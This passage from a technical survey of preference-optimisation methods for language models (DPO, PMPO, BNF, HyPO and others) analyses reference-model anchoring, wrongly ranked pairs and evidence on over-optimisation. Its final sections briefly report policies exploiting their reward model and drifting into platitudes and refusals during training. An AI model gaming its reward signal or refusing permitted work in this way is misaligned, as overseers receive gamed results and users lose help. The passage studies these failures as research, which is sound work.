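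The choice matters, for example, when the reference model assigns probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% to three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and annotators have only said that *a* is better than *b*. The DPO loss permits a policy that assigns 50% each to *a* and *c*, although *c* is the worst of the three. Fine-tuning on the preferred response leads to a policy that always produces *a*, which eliminates *c* but also all variety. With the reference model as the baseline, *c* stays at 10%, because only the anchor affects its probability.

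Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall against any well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to $C^2/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ measures coverage. They also report that RPO beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

Huang and colleagues object that such guarantees need a convex class of policies, which real networks do not form. In their example with four responses, the class contains two candidate reward functions, identical except that the rewards of the two rare responses are swapped. The supervised loss is the same for both functions, so it gives no basis for choosing which rare response to avoid. A convex class would also contain their average, which gives both rare responses the same intermediate reward. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a supervised loss fails without convexity. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since a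 large network can represent many intermediate policies even if it cannot represent every average.

Fisch and colleagues derive the same forward-KL term by optimising against the worst reward model in a set. They state the result for a finite list of reward models, but if the list contains two exactly opposite ones, the best worst-case policy is the reference model, which is optimal for neither. The equivalence therefore also requires a convex set, meaning one that includes the averages of its members. In their summarisation experiments, which used a weak anchor (a weight of at most 0.01), DPO with this anchor alone offered no advantage over the distillation methods. An anchor also provides no information about bias in the labels.

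### What carries over to the three-part loss

The degenerate policies that Fisch and colleagues describe depend on the loss comparing the two responses only with each other. A maximum-likelihood term or a forward-KL anchor rules them out, because either grows without limit as the preferred response's probability approaches zero. But a related problem returns if the term that lowers the probability of dispreferred responses is unbounded, as in PMPO, which has no optimum when its anchor is too weak. BNF raises the probability of preferred responses directly, but has no anchor to determine where training should stop.

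The chi-squared objection applies even more to forward-KL anchors than to reverse-KL ones. In the table of divergences, the forward KL stays at 0.69 however rare the newly favoured response was under the reference model. If a network generalises wrongly and starts to produce a new kind of bad response, the anchors in PMPO and EXPO penalise the change only for the probability it takes from other responses.

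The ideal optimum of PMPO looks better. When all samples come from the reference model, it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(s(y)-V)$, where $s(y)$ is the chance that annotators accept the response. Maximising the acceptance rate under a chi-squared penalty gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{s(y)-V}{\bar s-V},$$

provided that $s(y)$ is above $V$ for every response. This is the same policy. One exact round of PMPO therefore limits how much any response can gain, though the gains can compound when the reference model moves. The formula also assumes that the acceptance rate of every response is known, so it does not give PMPO the guarantee of χPO, which covers estimation from a finite dataset.

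The result of Liu and colleagues carries over least to methods with a separate anchor. Their derivation needs a preference loss that is also the likelihood of a reward model, as DPO's is. The separate push-down terms in PMPO and BNF do not have this form, so the bound does not apply to them. EXPO's compositional loss comes closest to this form, since it combines a Bradley-Terry likelihood with a supervised loss on samples from the reference model.

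### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

Anchoring can also preserve the reference model's errors, which training is meant to correct. In the example with four outputs, the reference model gives the dispreferred output a probability of 40% and the preferred one 20%. With $a=b=0.5$, the three-part loss reverses this order only if the anchor's weight is below 5. The loss has an optimum only if the weight is above 1.25, because a weaker anchor does not stop the push-down term from driving the dispreferred output's probability towards zero.

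Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyse the same problem in DPO. Write $\delta=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ for a policy's margin in favour of the preferred response. The RLHF optimum satisfies

$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a reward difference of 1 shifts the log-probability margin between two responses by 10 towards the better one. If the reference model favours the worse response by 20, the optimal policy still favours that response by 10. DPO training can likewise lower the loss while the worse response remains more probable.

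Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair correctly, which is too strong a claim. With enough labels from a Bradley-Terry population, the DPO loss is lowest at the margin in the formula, whether that margin is positive or negative. Their condition instead determines whether the optimum that both methods share agrees with the annotators. Their correction adds constraints to the RLHF objective, which raise the margin in the loss so that its effective target is never negative. One version needs no reward model. They call the method constrained preference optimisation, but it is unrelated to the CPO loss in the earlier comparisons.

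Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, focus on the strength of the gradient. Suppose $\beta=1$, the reference model's margin is $-3$ and training has raised the policy's margin to $-1$. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but DPO's weight has already dropped from 0.50 to 0.12. They call this premature satisfaction. Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative:

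$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta-\max\{0,\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)\big].$$

The weight in the example becomes 0.73. HyPO is identical to DPO on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

BNF has a version of this problem. Once a dispreferred token's probability falls below the reference model's, BNF lowers it less and less strongly, even if the token is still the most likely choice.

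Wrongly ranked pairs are common. On UltraFeedback, about 45% of pairs had a negative margin even when the reference model was a Llama-3-8B already trained with SimPO. This figure probably overstates the number of real errors, because a negative margin may only mean that the preferred response was longer. A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so longer responses are less probable regardless of quality. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the log-probability of a 200-token response is 10.5 lower than that of a 100-token response.

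An earlier experiment also suggests that correcting the order of a pair does not necessarily improve the policy. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two models with DPO on UltraFeedback at different values of $\beta$. In the table, quality is the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, and ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the better response a higher probability.

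| β | Mistral-7B: quality | Ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B: quality | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% | 10.0 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

As the constraint weakened, ranking accuracy rose steadily, but answer quality peaked and then fell. At $\beta=0.01$, Tulu ranked far more pairs correctly than before training but wrote worse answers. The common default of 0.1 still constrained both models too tightly. Weakening the constraint also gave more tokens extreme changes in probability, similar to the outlier tokens that Im and colleagues found. A stronger reference model helped only if it was similar to the model being trained.

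HyPO removes the reference model's influence on exactly the pairs where the policy has to move furthest, so its effect over long training matters as much as its benchmark scores.

### Missing curves and comparisons with on-policy RL

No published sweep of training length or KL budget appears to show where quality peaks for PMPO, BNF, PRO or C2-DPO. The closest evidence is how PMPO and PRO behaved during training. In Abdolmaleki and colleagues' language experiment, PMPO began to exploit its reward model partway through. Guo and colleagues found that PRO's win rate stayed steady while DPO's declined. PRO therefore has the most direct evidence of resistance to over-optimisation, though only from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

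There also seems to be no comparison of any of these four methods with on-policy reinforcement learning on language models from 2025 or 2026. Yuan and colleagues explicitly leave on-policy RLHF out of their tests of HyPO. The closest evidence is in *Beyond RLHF*, where RLHF beats PMLE by a wide margin at a similar KL. This suggests that a regulariser may not fully replace new, scored responses, although RLHF's separate reward model and extra computation could also explain part of the margin.

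Fresh samples address the lack of coverage directly. If the policy becomes more likely to produce a new kind of response, the next batch contains it, and a person or a reward model can give it a low score. Huang and colleagues note that collecting such feedback is often too costly. A fixed reward model is cheaper, but the policy can still exploit its mistakes. The curves of Gao and colleagues illustrate this, as do the platitudes and refusals in the SuperHF experiments.
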